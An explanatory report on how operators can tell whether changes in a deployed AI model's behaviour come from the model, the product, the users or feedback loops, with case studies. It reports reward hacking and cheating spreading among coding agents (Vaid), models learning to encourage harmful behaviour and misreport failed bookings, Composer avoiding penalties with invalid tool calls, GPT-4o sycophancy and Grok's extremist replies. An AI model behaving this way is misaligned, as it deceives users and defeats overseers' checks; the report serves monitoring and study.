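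An operator who can't keep the old model can use an unchanged open-weight model as a reference. Each month, the reference model answers a fresh sample of real first messages, and the judge scores its replies. Because this model is fixed, a rise in its flattery rate from 8% in November to 11% in December would mean that the requests had changed in a way that prompts more flattery. This doesn't show the exact effect on the commercial model, which may react differently to the same requests. But if the commercial model's rate rises while the reference rate stays flat, that is good evidence that something changed on the provider's side or in the product.

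### Changes within a group

The decomposition assumes that conversations in the same group are alike in the two periods. Suppose that in two thirds of relationship conversations, users want help with a message, and the disempowerment rate is 4%. The other third are about whether to leave a partner, and the rate is 16%. The rate for all relationship conversations is then 8%. If the split becomes half and half around Valentine's Day, the rate rises to 10% even though the model hasn't changed. The formula would then attribute 0.15 points of the overall rise to changed rates, as it would if a new model had caused the increase. Running both models on both sets of requests would avoid this mistake, because the old model's rate would also be 10% on the new relationship requests.

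Who uses a model and how they use it can both change with the calendar. Anthropic's 2026 data show that work requests on nights and weekends come less from low-paid occupations and more from high-paid ones, even after excluding computing and mathematical jobs. The category "work" therefore covers a different mix of requests on a Sunday than on a Tuesday. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) uses seven measures of behaviour to compare how students used course chatbots in ordinary weeks and at assessment peaks. Their behaviour shifted in all four courses where the chatbot was optional. An operator who grouped these conversations by course would find a different rate at assessment peaks, even though the course, and perhaps the students, had stayed the same.

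Smaller groups reduce the problem, but groups that are too small contain too few conversations to give a usable rate. Repeating the decomposition with finer groups is a sensible check. If splitting 10 topics into 50 moves most of the effect from the rates to the mix, the original groups were too coarse, and there may be further shifts within the 50.

### Cues about the user

The model may give different answers to two people who want the same thing, because of how they write or what they reveal about themselves. A change in the mix of users can therefore change how often a behaviour occurs within a topic, even if the model's weights stay the same.

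Models respond to personal details, as Facchini's audit showed for a founder's university and Hagar's trials for a user's favourite publisher. The evidence that they respond to writing style is weaker. In Anthropic's 2026 data, the reading level of Claude's replies had a correlation of 0.87 with that of the prompts and averaged about one year of education higher. Much of this correlation must come from the task, since an academic paper and the request for one both tend to use academic language. If the model also adapts to the user's style, an influx of schoolchildren would make its replies simpler in every topic. Massenkoff and colleagues found that prompts became simpler between November 2025 and February 2026, with the average education needed to understand them falling from 12.2 to 11.9 years.

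An operator can test for this much as it does for the date. It rewrites each of several hundred real requests in the style of a teenager and in the style of an office worker, keeping the content the same. Two neutral rewordings serve as a control. If the teenage versions draw flattery 4 percentage points more often, and the share of teenagers rises by 10 points in the holidays, the overall rate should rise by about 0.4 points. This would explain only a small part of a rise from 8% to 11%.

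Replaying old requests captures these cues only if they are still in the text. Removing names, ages and spelling mistakes to protect privacy may remove the details that changed the model's answers. Notes from the product's memory are also easy to lose.

### Users who adapt

Existing users change how they use a model as they get to know it. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) followed individual ChatGPT users and found that their conversations covered a wider range of topics over time, including more sensitive ones such as mental health. Following a fixed set of users removes the effect of new arrivals, but not the effect of existing users changing their habits.

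Experience is also linked to better results. Massenkoff and colleagues compared people who had joined Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The earlier users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude, and about 3 points more likely when both groups were doing the same narrowly defined task. The difference may partly reflect who joined early and who stayed. Either way, if new users drawn by an advertisement cut the share of experienced users from 60% to 40%, success within each task should fall by about 0.6 points, which would make an unchanged model look slightly worse.

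An operator can compare people at the same stage, for example users in their first week in May with users in their first week in December. This controls for experience, but the people who join in December may differ from those who join in May. Statistical methods can't fully solve this, because the time since sign-up is always the current date minus the sign-up date. A steady trend over calendar time could equally be a combination of growing experience and a change in who signs up. Replaying stored requests avoids this problem because the requests stay the same.

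### Users drawn in by the model

A change in users is hardest to separate from a change in the model when the new model itself attracts different users or questions. A warmer model, for example, might attract more people who want to talk about their relationships. The share of such conversations would grow, and the decomposition would attribute the rise in disempowerment to the changed mix of conversations. This would be arithmetically correct, even though the rise would not have happened without the new model.

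Sharma and colleagues note that different models attract different people, and that a release can change who uses Claude, who rates it and how they behave. *Bowling with ChatGPT* reports that the range of topics widened markedly after the release of GPT-4o. These observations are consistent with the model affecting its users, but advertising and new features can have the same effect.

Sharma and colleagues also found that in months when a high-risk topic was more popular, its disempowerment rate tended to be higher. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and 0.83 for personal relationships. These correlations rest on only about 14 months, and any two series that both rise steadily will correlate strongly whatever the cause, so they are only weak evidence that people are drawn to the behaviour. Correlating month-to-month changes would be a better test.

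A randomised rollout handles this problem better than running both models on stored requests, which ignores any effect the new model has on what people ask. The provider, or a customer that can choose between two snapshots, assigns each user at random to the old or the new model for several weeks. The two groups start out alike on average, and the season, the news and any advertising affect both. If users of the new model later ask more about relationships than users of the old one, the model caused that difference. The difference in overall rates between the groups includes both how the model responds to a given request and how it changes what people ask.

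The experiment has to assign each user, not each conversation, to a model, because someone who switches between models every day can't adapt to either. The analysis should also count everyone assigned to each model, including those who stop using it, because a model that drives away sceptical users could otherwise seem to make people more trusting. The experiment won't measure how many people signed up because they heard about the new model. Comparing the change in sign-ups after the launch with the change over the same period for a similar product that did not change can give a rough estimate.

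## Checking whether user feedback and retraining are moving the model

A new model can change what people ask, and over a longer period users can influence how later models behave. Users react to an answer, for example by clicking thumbs-up, keeping a suggested edit or coming back the next day. The provider then trains the next model on these reactions, or on the answers themselves, which makes some behaviours more common. Users' reactions to that model are used in the following round of training.

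Training on user ratings and training on an earlier model's answers can produce different feedback loops. Ratings favour whatever users like, which may include flattery. A habit in the earlier model's answers can carry over to the new model even if no user liked it. Kaplan notes that providers increasingly train on filtered model outputs.

A round of feedback and retraining takes weeks or months for most chatbots, but it can be much faster. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on live users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. Composer could therefore go through about twelve updates between Friday evening and Monday morning, mostly based on weekend users' reactions. Its behaviour on Monday could differ from Friday's because a different population had shaped it. Cursor has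 not published a comparison of Friday and Monday behaviour, but an operator could make one by sending the same probes at both times.

### A simple model of retraining

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, set out the standard theory of such loops. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let θ_t be the parameters of the model now in use, D(θ_t) the distribution of data that results from using it, and ℓ the loss, a measure of error. The next model is

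θ_(t+1) = argmin_θ E_(Z ~ D(θ_t)) [ℓ(Z; θ)]

Retraining produces the model with the lowest average loss on data that the current model helped to produce. A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. A stable model isn't necessarily the best one available, because another model might have a lower loss on the data that it helps to produce.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. If the data respond more strongly, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the best prediction for the new data is 0 whenever the current model predicts at least ½, and 1 otherwise, so successive models alternate between 1 and 0 forever. The training loss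 of a large language model doesn't have the simple shape the theorem requires, so the theorem offers intuition about retraining these models but doesn't guarantee that it will converge.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies a simpler case in which the next model is a fixed signal plus a multiple of the current model. Applied to a chatbot's flattery rate x, this becomes

x_(t+1) = s + b × x_t

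where s is the part that doesn't depend on the current model and b is the strength of the feedback. If b is between −1 and 1, the rate settles at s/(1 − b). With s = 6% and b = 0.4, a rate that starts at 8% rises to 9.2%, then 9.68%, and levels off at 10%. The loop also magnifies other changes. A lasting rise of 1 point in s eventually raises flattery by 1.7 points. If b is greater than 1, the rate keeps growing until something outside the formula stops it.

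Three successive models are enough to calculate b:

b = (x₃ − x₂) / (x₂ − x₁) = (9.68 − 9.20) / (9.20 − 8.00) = 0.4

In practice, sampling noise swamps such small differences. Estimating b to within ±0.2 with 95% confidence would take about 180,000 independent answers from each model, though reusing the same prompts would reduce that number. The calculation also assumes that s stays constant. Hardt shows that the ratio no longer isolates the feedback if s changes between rounds, and almost every commercial release uses a new training recipe.

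Seasons can change s too. Perdomo and colleagues assume that a given model produces the same data on any date. Hardt drops this assumption and shows that if s and b repeat with a fixed period, and the feedback is not too strong, the models settle into a repeating cycle. Suppose a provider retrains every month, b is 0.4, and s follows a smooth yearly wave that peaks in mid-December. The formula then gives a wave in the model's flattery that is about one and a half times as high and peaks about a month and a half later, around the end of January. A date in the system prompt would affect the model in December itself, so the delay could help distinguish the two causes.

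Hardt also models training on a mixture of real and generated text. If a share λ of the training data comes from the latest model, the gap between the model and the real data is multiplied by λ each round. Even when 80% of the text is generated, only about a tenth of the gap remains after ten rounds. But if the provider keeps all the old generated text and adds new data in the same proportions, the gap shrinks roughly as t^(−0.2), where t is the number of rounds. It then takes around 100,000 rounds to shrink the gap to a tenth, so a habit can persist almost indefinitely if old outputs stay in the training data.

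In this version of the model, a habit can persist but can't grow, because the copying doesn't favour any particular kind of text. The habit can grow only if something selects for it, such as a reward or a filter.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that grew in this way. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared mostly in metaphors and seemed harmless, but they became more common with GPT-5.4.

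OpenAI then compared the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. One of them, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that asked for playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Relative to the other responses, its rate was

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as high. This comparison led OpenAI to reject the idea that the model was simply following an internet trend, which should have affected all personalities more evenly.

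The comparison rules out a trend that affects everyone alike, but not a trend among people who choose Nerdy, who may talk more about fantasy games. It also can't distinguish a change in the model from a change in the mix of users. Because the goblin rate is 78 times as high with Nerdy as without it, a rise in Nerdy's share of responses from zero to 2.5% would almost triple the overall rate, even if the model didn't change.

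An audit of the training rewards provides stronger evidence. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score answers containing those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Because each comparison used the same task, a change in users or their questions can't explain the difference in scores. OpenAI doesn't report the number of datasets or the size of the difference, so it is hard to judge how strongly the reward favoured these words.

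The reward applied only to training with the Nerdy prompt, but the habit of mentioning goblins spread beyond it. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. If both rates double, the ratio between them stays at 78, so a chart of Nerdy's share of mentions would have stayed nearly flat while goblins became more common in both cases.

OpenAI attributes the spread of creature words to a training loop that doesn't need users' reactions. The reward made these words more common in answers generated during training. Some of those answers then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, which made the words more common still. OpenAI found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog"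 were legitimate.

In mid-March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned the creatures less often. But GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause, mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left Nerdy responses out of the comparison. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, so users choosing it can't explain the increase. OpenAI removed the Nerdy reward, filtered creature words out of its training data and added an instruction to Codex to suppress them. The most direct test of the reward's effect would be to repeat the same training without it, but OpenAI does not report doing this.

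An operator can look for similar habits by giving each new model and its predecessor the same few thousand prompts and listing the words whose frequency rose most. With tens of thousands of words to compare, some will become more frequent by chance, so the operator should check the list against a second set of prompts.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

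OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was behaving badly, and late that night it edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. A monitor would have recorded two corrections close together, first to the system prompt and then to the weights.

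The update had passed OpenAI's offline tests, which covered areas including maths, coding and general chat performance, but none of the tests used to approve a launch specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had also tried the update on a small number of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that this version, known internally as HH, won the trial because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

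The trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured users' approval, which the training had also rewarded. A model that won approval through flattery would do well in both training and the trial. To catch this, a trial needs a measure that doesn't depend on whether the user is pleased.

One such measure is how much the model's praise depends on the quality of what it praises. After the release, a user asked about opening a café that served soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". An operator could write several hundred business plans, half sound and half hopeless, and compare the praise for each half. A model that was only warmer would still praise the sound plans more, while a flattering model would show a smaller gap between the two halves.

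Scoring replies from the trial for flattery should also have worked, and there would have been plenty of data. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so a trial on one user in 10,000 would have included 50,000 people. About 1,500 scored answers from each version are enough to detect a rise in flattery from 8% to 11%. The need for such a test was clear beforehand. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and Adler, in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, argues that OpenAI should definitely have had one.

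An operator should also compare every candidate with one fixed, older snapshot, or with stored answers from it if the provider has retired it. Comparing each model only with the one before it can miss a series of small increases in sycophancy. The version that OpenAI restored came from late March, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count it among those that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called too sycophantic. A comparison between HH and its predecessor would therefore have understated how far ChatGPT had moved.

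It is uncertain how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams attributed the problem to putting too much weight on conversations that users had liked, while OpenAI's early assessment attributed it to the combination of changes. Neither account describes versions of the update trained with one of the changes left out. OpenAI also withdrew the update within days, so the episode shows only one pass through the loop from users' reactions to a new model.

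### When only a few users reward bad behaviour

Half a year before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) showed in simulations that training on user ratings could make a model encourage harmful behaviour and mislead users. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by language models. Some users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and gave better ratings if it encouraged them. Within a few rounds, the model did so. In another setting, the model told users that a failed booking had succeeded.

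The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible to this kind of encouragement, and gave them background details suggesting gullibility or dependence on the chatbot. After training, the model encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and treated the rest appropriately. The result held even when the text did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original, presumably because they lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour. A random sample of live traffic would do a little better. If the model misbehaved in every conversation with susceptible users, the overall rate of misbehaviour would rise by about two percentage points, and a sample of 500 conversations would include about ten with those users. A more efficient method is to write each probe in two versions, one with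 signs of loneliness or dependence and one without, and track the difference between the answers.

Fixing the training was also difficult. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about its failures but started to talk users out of booking. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful therapy answers, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it did improve the model's scores on the standard tests.

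These experiments used simulated users and small models, so they show what such training can do but not how often it happens in commercial products. Cursor's later work provides evidence from real users, though of much less harmful behaviour. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool request, such as a faulty command to read a file. Composer then began to send invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. It also avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

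Cursor noticed the second problem because it was monitoring how often Composer edited code, and it changed the reward before the rate collapsed. Operators should therefore track behaviours that can help a model avoid a bad score, such as refusals, questions and failed tool requests. In a trial with users, one update to Composer increased the share of edits that remained in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. These measures are probably close to what the training rewarded, so the trial has some of the same weakness as OpenAI's. Cursor also runs a separate set of tests before each release.

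### The same alias two months apart

Outsiders can usually see that a model has changed, but not whether its users contributed to the change. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared two tests of the alias gpt-5-chat-latest. The first came from SpiralBench, an existing benchmark, shortly after GPT-5's launch in August 2025, and Kirgis and colleagues ran the second in early October. Both used the same 14 opening prompts on subjects such as conspiracy theories and delusions of grandeur. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns.

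In August, harmful behaviours such as reinforcing delusions outweighed helpful ones such as pushing back by about ten to one, but by October the ratio had roughly reversed. GPT-4o's results were roughly the same on both dates, so a change in the judge or the simulated user is unlikely to explain the reversal. Different teams ran the two tests, with only fourteen conversations in each, but a change this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

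A feedback loop driven by user approval should make a model more agreeable, but this change went the other way, so deliberate retraining seems a better explanation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention an October update that, according to OpenAI, helped the model recognise users in distress and calm the conversation. Kirgis and colleagues could not determine what had changed behind the alias.

They also found that a model's behaviour through the API poorly predicts its behaviour in the product whose users supply the ratings. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, and ChatGPT referred users to outside help 40 times as often as the API did.

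An operator with access to ratings can check whether an update moved the model in the direction that users reward. Before the update, the operator measures how much more often users approve of answers that contain each of about 30 behaviours, such as praise, jokes and disagreement. The answers compared should be to similar requests, because some topics get better ratings whatever the model does. After the update, the operator sends a fixed set of probes and measures how much the frequency of each behaviour has changed. If ratings drove the update, the behaviours that users liked should have increased most. With 30 independent behaviours, a correlation of about 0.36 between user approval and change in frequency would be significant at the 5% level.

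Such a correlation would be suggestive but not conclusive, because paid raters may like the same things as users. The provider can test this decisively by training the update twice, once with the user ratings and once without, and giving both versions the same prompts.

### Loops that leave the weights alone

A model's surroundings can also create a feedback loop without retraining. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Its developer, xAI, blamed an update that was active for 16 hours and made Grok susceptible to the content of users' posts, including extremist ones. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes the company as saying the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

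Willison (2025) reproduces xAI's list of the instructions at fault, which the company identified through experiments. One told Grok to understand a post's tone, context and language and to reflect them in its reply. Because Grok replied in public, an extreme answer could draw more extreme posts, which could then shape its later replies. xAI's explanation shows that posts influenced Grok, but it is unknown how much Grok's own replies contributed. The language model also mattered, since another model might have refused to follow the same instructions.

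A fixed probe sent without surrounding posts could have missed much of this. An operator of a similar product should place the same neutral question under a friendly thread and a hostile one, and measure how much more hostile the second answer is. If that difference grows after an edit to the instructions, the product has become more vulnerable to this kind of loop.

AI agents that work together can influence one another in the same way. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. When agents based on gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read a shared record of its teammates' earlier code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4%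 of those that saw only honest work.

A further experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first column shows how much the starting rate depends on the instructions. Vaid traced the high rate among gpt-5.6-luna agents with an empty record to a single sentence stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

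In networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but it reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so these rates are weak evidence of how often cheating starts in ordinary use.

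Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of agents that saw one in the record still cheated. That figure alone is weak evidence, because in another experiment 33% of team agents cheated when the record was empty. But when Vaid changed only the label on a cheat, most agents copied it even when the record marked it as rejected.

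Probes sent to a single agent can therefore badly underestimate what a team will do. An operator should test agents with an empty record and with one that contains an accepted cheat, and check whether the behaviour survives a fresh start. Vaid also gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, the cheating rate on that problem was 70% if the first record had contained an accepted cheat and 32% if it had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. If clearing the conversation, memory and shared files returns a behaviour to its usual rate, the loop probably ran through the text the agents read, not their weights.

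## Finding the cause after an alarm

An alarm means that a measured rate has probably moved, but the cause could be the model, the product, the users or the monitor itself. The operator should start with checks that take little effort, especially those that could make the others unnecessary, and leave anything that disturbs users until last. A sensible order is to confirm the change with a fresh sample, check the judge and the logging, consult the change log, and compare the model alone with the full product. The operator can then split the results by user group and version, change the date given to the model, replay old traffic, and finally reverse the suspected change.

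If the behaviour is dangerous, the operator should skip ahead to reversing the change that most likely caused it, as OpenAI did with the update that made GPT-4o flatter users. The operator should keep a copy of the faulty version to study afterwards.

### The order of checks

Suppose half of a monitor's alarms are false, and we retest each alarm on a fresh sample at the 5% significance level. If the test detects 80% of real changes, it would confirm 40 of every 50 real alarms and 2.5 of every 50 false ones, so about 94% of confirmed alarms would be real.

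A real change may be over before anyone draws the new sample. On 10 February 2026, demand for a GPT-5.2 model exceeded capacity and conversations failed for about 105 minutes, according to OpenAI's incident report (2026). To confirm such a short episode, the operator needs unscored conversations from the same hours.

The operator can check the judge and the logging next, because a fault in either can look like almost any other cause. Rescoring old replies shows whether the judge has changed. To check the logging, the operator can count each day's records and empty fields. For example, if an update stops the software from saving some of the longest replies, the average logged length will fall even though users see no difference.

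A useful change log covers the model name, the system prompt, the product version, the reasoning effort, server incidents and feature flags, which are switches that turn part of a product on for some users. A log entry whose date matches the change in behaviour is only a possible cause. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) describes an update to GPT-5.2 Instant that reached API customers through the alias gpt-5.2-chat-latest. OpenAI released it on 10 February, the day of the capacity shortfall. The update could explain a change in tone that was still there a week later, but the shortfall could not.

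Comparing the bare model with the full product can rule out many causes at once. If only the product's answers have changed, the operator can concentrate on the prompt, memory, tools and settings. Splitting the results by user group and version takes little extra work because the data already exist. A date-swap test needs new requests and tests only one explanation. Replaying old traffic takes more work, but it can distinguish a change in users from a change in the product.

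Reversing a suspected change gives the strongest evidence if the operator reverses it for a random half of users. If the operator reverses it for everyone, a recovery might have another cause. With two suspected changes, the operator can divide users into four random groups and reverse neither change, only the first, only the second, or both. This also shows whether the changes do more harm together.

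### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding tool, in which a Claude model reads and edits files and runs commands. In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that it had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, which also affected two related products but not the API.

| In force | Change | Models | Affected use |
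|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Anyone who kept the default |
| 26 March to 10 April | Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Sessions left idle for over an hour |
| 16 to 20 April | Word limits in the system prompt | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Apparently all sessions with these models |

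Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change in a dialog box and later made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium. After further complaints, the company restored the higher default.

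The 26 March change was meant to save time but contained a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back to it on every turn, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic caches recently processed text, which makes the next request cheaper, but the cached text expires if the user stays away. The server then has to process the whole conversation again, so Anthropic wanted to drop the old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour.

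The software kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn, leaving only the most recent block. As the model had less and less record of its reasons, users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. The deletions also made each new request miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some people used up their allowances unusually fast.

The third change was meant to make Opus 4.7 less wordy. The new instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and found no loss of quality.

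### Why this looked like a vague decline

Only the changes to effort and caching overlapped, from 26 March to 7 April. None of the three changes was in force between 10 and 16 April. Over seven weeks, quality should therefore have fallen twice, recovered in two steps, and fallen again. A user who always used high effort and never left a session idle might have noticed nothing until 16 April, while one who left sessions open overnight had trouble from late March.

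Averaging over all users also hides a fault that affects only some of them. Suppose the tool normally completes 80% of tasks, and the caching bug cuts this to 70% in the tenth of sessions that have been idle. The overall rate falls by one point, to 79%. Detecting that drop takes about 25,600 scored sessions in each period, but detecting the ten-point drop takes only about 290 idle sessions. Even if the operator had to draw 2,900 sessions at random to find those 290, they would need far less data. In general, if a fault affects a share f of traffic, including the unaffected traffic multiplies the number of sessions needed by roughly 1/f².

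Anthropic began looking into the reports in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback. Neither staff use nor its tests reproduced the problems. The tests had shown a small loss for the effort setting, but the company misjudged what users wanted and thought the loss was worth accepting.

Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test missed the caching bug because it appeared only after an idle hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other, a change in how the tool displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Testing the public version therefore didn't reveal the bug, and finding the cause took over a week.

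Idle sessions were routine for some people, although Anthropic calls them a corner case. Willison (2026) had 11 idle sessions open after closing dozens more, and estimated spending more time in them than in new ones. A test set built from typical sessions can miss a situation that heavy users face every day.

### Splits that would have exposed each change

To isolate the effect of the effort change, an operator would compare users who kept the default with users who had already chosen their own level. Both groups used the model during the same month, but the new default applied only to the first group. Comparing medium with high effort after 4 March would be less reliable, because people who switched back to high may have had harder tasks.

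For the caching bug, the useful variable is the longest gap between messages in a session. Work done after an hour's gap should get worse from 26 March, while work in other sessions should not. The right baseline is sessions with similar gaps from before that date, because the jobs people return to after a break may be longer or harder than others. The share of requests that miss the cache would have been an even better signal, and measuring it doesn't require a judge. One miss is normal after a break, but misses on every later turn would suggest a fault.

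The new prompt arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7, so a chart of the whole product would have mixed the effects of both. People who stayed on Opus 4.6 got the new prompt without a new model. A drop among them on 16 April would therefore point to the prompt.

Anthropic found the harm by ablation, that is, by deleting lines of the system prompt to see what each one does. It ran a broader set of evaluations than it had before the launch, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company then removed the word limits.

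The earlier tests could easily have missed an effect of this size. Suppose the tool completes 80% of tasks, the new line lowers this by three percentage points, and the two prompts give different results on 10% of tasks. Detecting the drop would take about 860 tasks. With 300 tasks, the chance of detecting it is less than 40%.

Testing many lines on many evaluations also produces false positives, and Anthropic does not say how many comparisons or tasks there were. Chance is a less likely explanation because the same drop appeared in two models, but repeating the test on new tasks would be more convincing.

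Some lines may do harm only in combination with others, and Anthropic says this one hurt coding quality together with other prompt changes. Testing every pair of lines in a 20-line prompt would take 190 runs. It takes fewer runs to restore the whole old prompt first and look for the responsible lines only if quality recovers.

Programmers often find a faulty version by bisection. They test the version halfway between a good one and a bad one, then repeat this on the half that must contain the fault. Finding one bad change among 64 versions takes six tests. But the method assumes a single change that stays in place. Anyone who had searched between 3 March and 18 April would have started with a version from late March, found it worse, and traced the problem back to the effort setting, but missed the caching bug and the word limits.

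### What one customer's logs could establish

Customers can do part of this work themselves. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) contains an analysis, written by Claude, of 6,852 Claude Code session files. Between 30 January and 12 February, the model read 6.6 files per edit. This ratio fell to 2.8 over the next three and a half weeks, and to 2.0 between 8 and 23 March.

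The analysis gives a reduction in the model's reasoning as the cause. Visible reasoning disappeared from the files on the customer's computer between 5 and 12 March, just as the complaints were growing. But Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that only the display had changed and that the model still reasoned, though the files no longer contained the text. Checking early whether the logging had changed would have prevented some of the confusion.

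Another measure in the analysis has a similar weakness. A script that caught phrases such as "should I continue?" fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. The customer wrote the script in response to the problem, so the earlier count may be zero only because nobody was counting. The ratio of reads to edits is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the script or on visible reasoning.

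Most of the fall in that ratio came before 4 March, so Anthropic's three changes can't explain it. The arrival of Opus 4.6 on 9 February fits the timing better. According to bcherny, that model sets its own reasoning length, a feature called adaptive thinking. The customer also went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to five or ten across ten projects in early March, which could have contributed to only the later part of the decline.

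The same files provide a weak test of server load as a cause. Before 8 March, estimated reasoning was 9.8% longer in the evening and at night than in working hours, but afterwards it was 17.7% shorter. benvanik's analysis attributes the new pattern to rationing when servers are busy. However, some hours have little data (1 a.m. has 13 blocks of reasoning), and the customer may have done different work at different times. Running fixed probes every hour would test this explanation properly.

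In a separate exchange, bcherny used Anthropic's records to rule out the effort setting as the cause of one customer's problems, since every request in the five sessions the customer reported used high effort. The turns in which the model invented facts contained no reasoning, while those with deep reasoning were correct. The sessions are a biased sample because the customer picked them for having gone wrong, but comparing turns within them holds the user and the product constant. A setting that switches off adaptive thinking also allows a direct test of whether the missing reasoning caused the errors.

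### When no single cause turns up

OpenAI's investigation of its coding agent, Codex, had a less clear-cut result. Complaints increased around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the company moved all its staff to the setup customers used and removed more than 60 feature flags, which left fewer differences to investigate. An improved feedback command let engineers trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that processed it.

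The team also built a statistical model of how hourly user retention varied with the language model, software version, time of day, hardware and type of subscription. It indicated that some older hardware performed slightly worse. Retention is a crude measure of quality, since people stop work for many reasons, but direct tests found the same problem, and OpenAI took the hardware out of service. A separate bug made the language model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team also found two extra newline characters in the requests, but these did not matter.

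One contributing cause was partly due to how people used Codex. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a summary, and OpenAI found in tests that performance falls with each summary in a session. The share of sessions with summaries had been rising. Quality can therefore decline because more people run into an existing weakness, even if no new fault has appeared.

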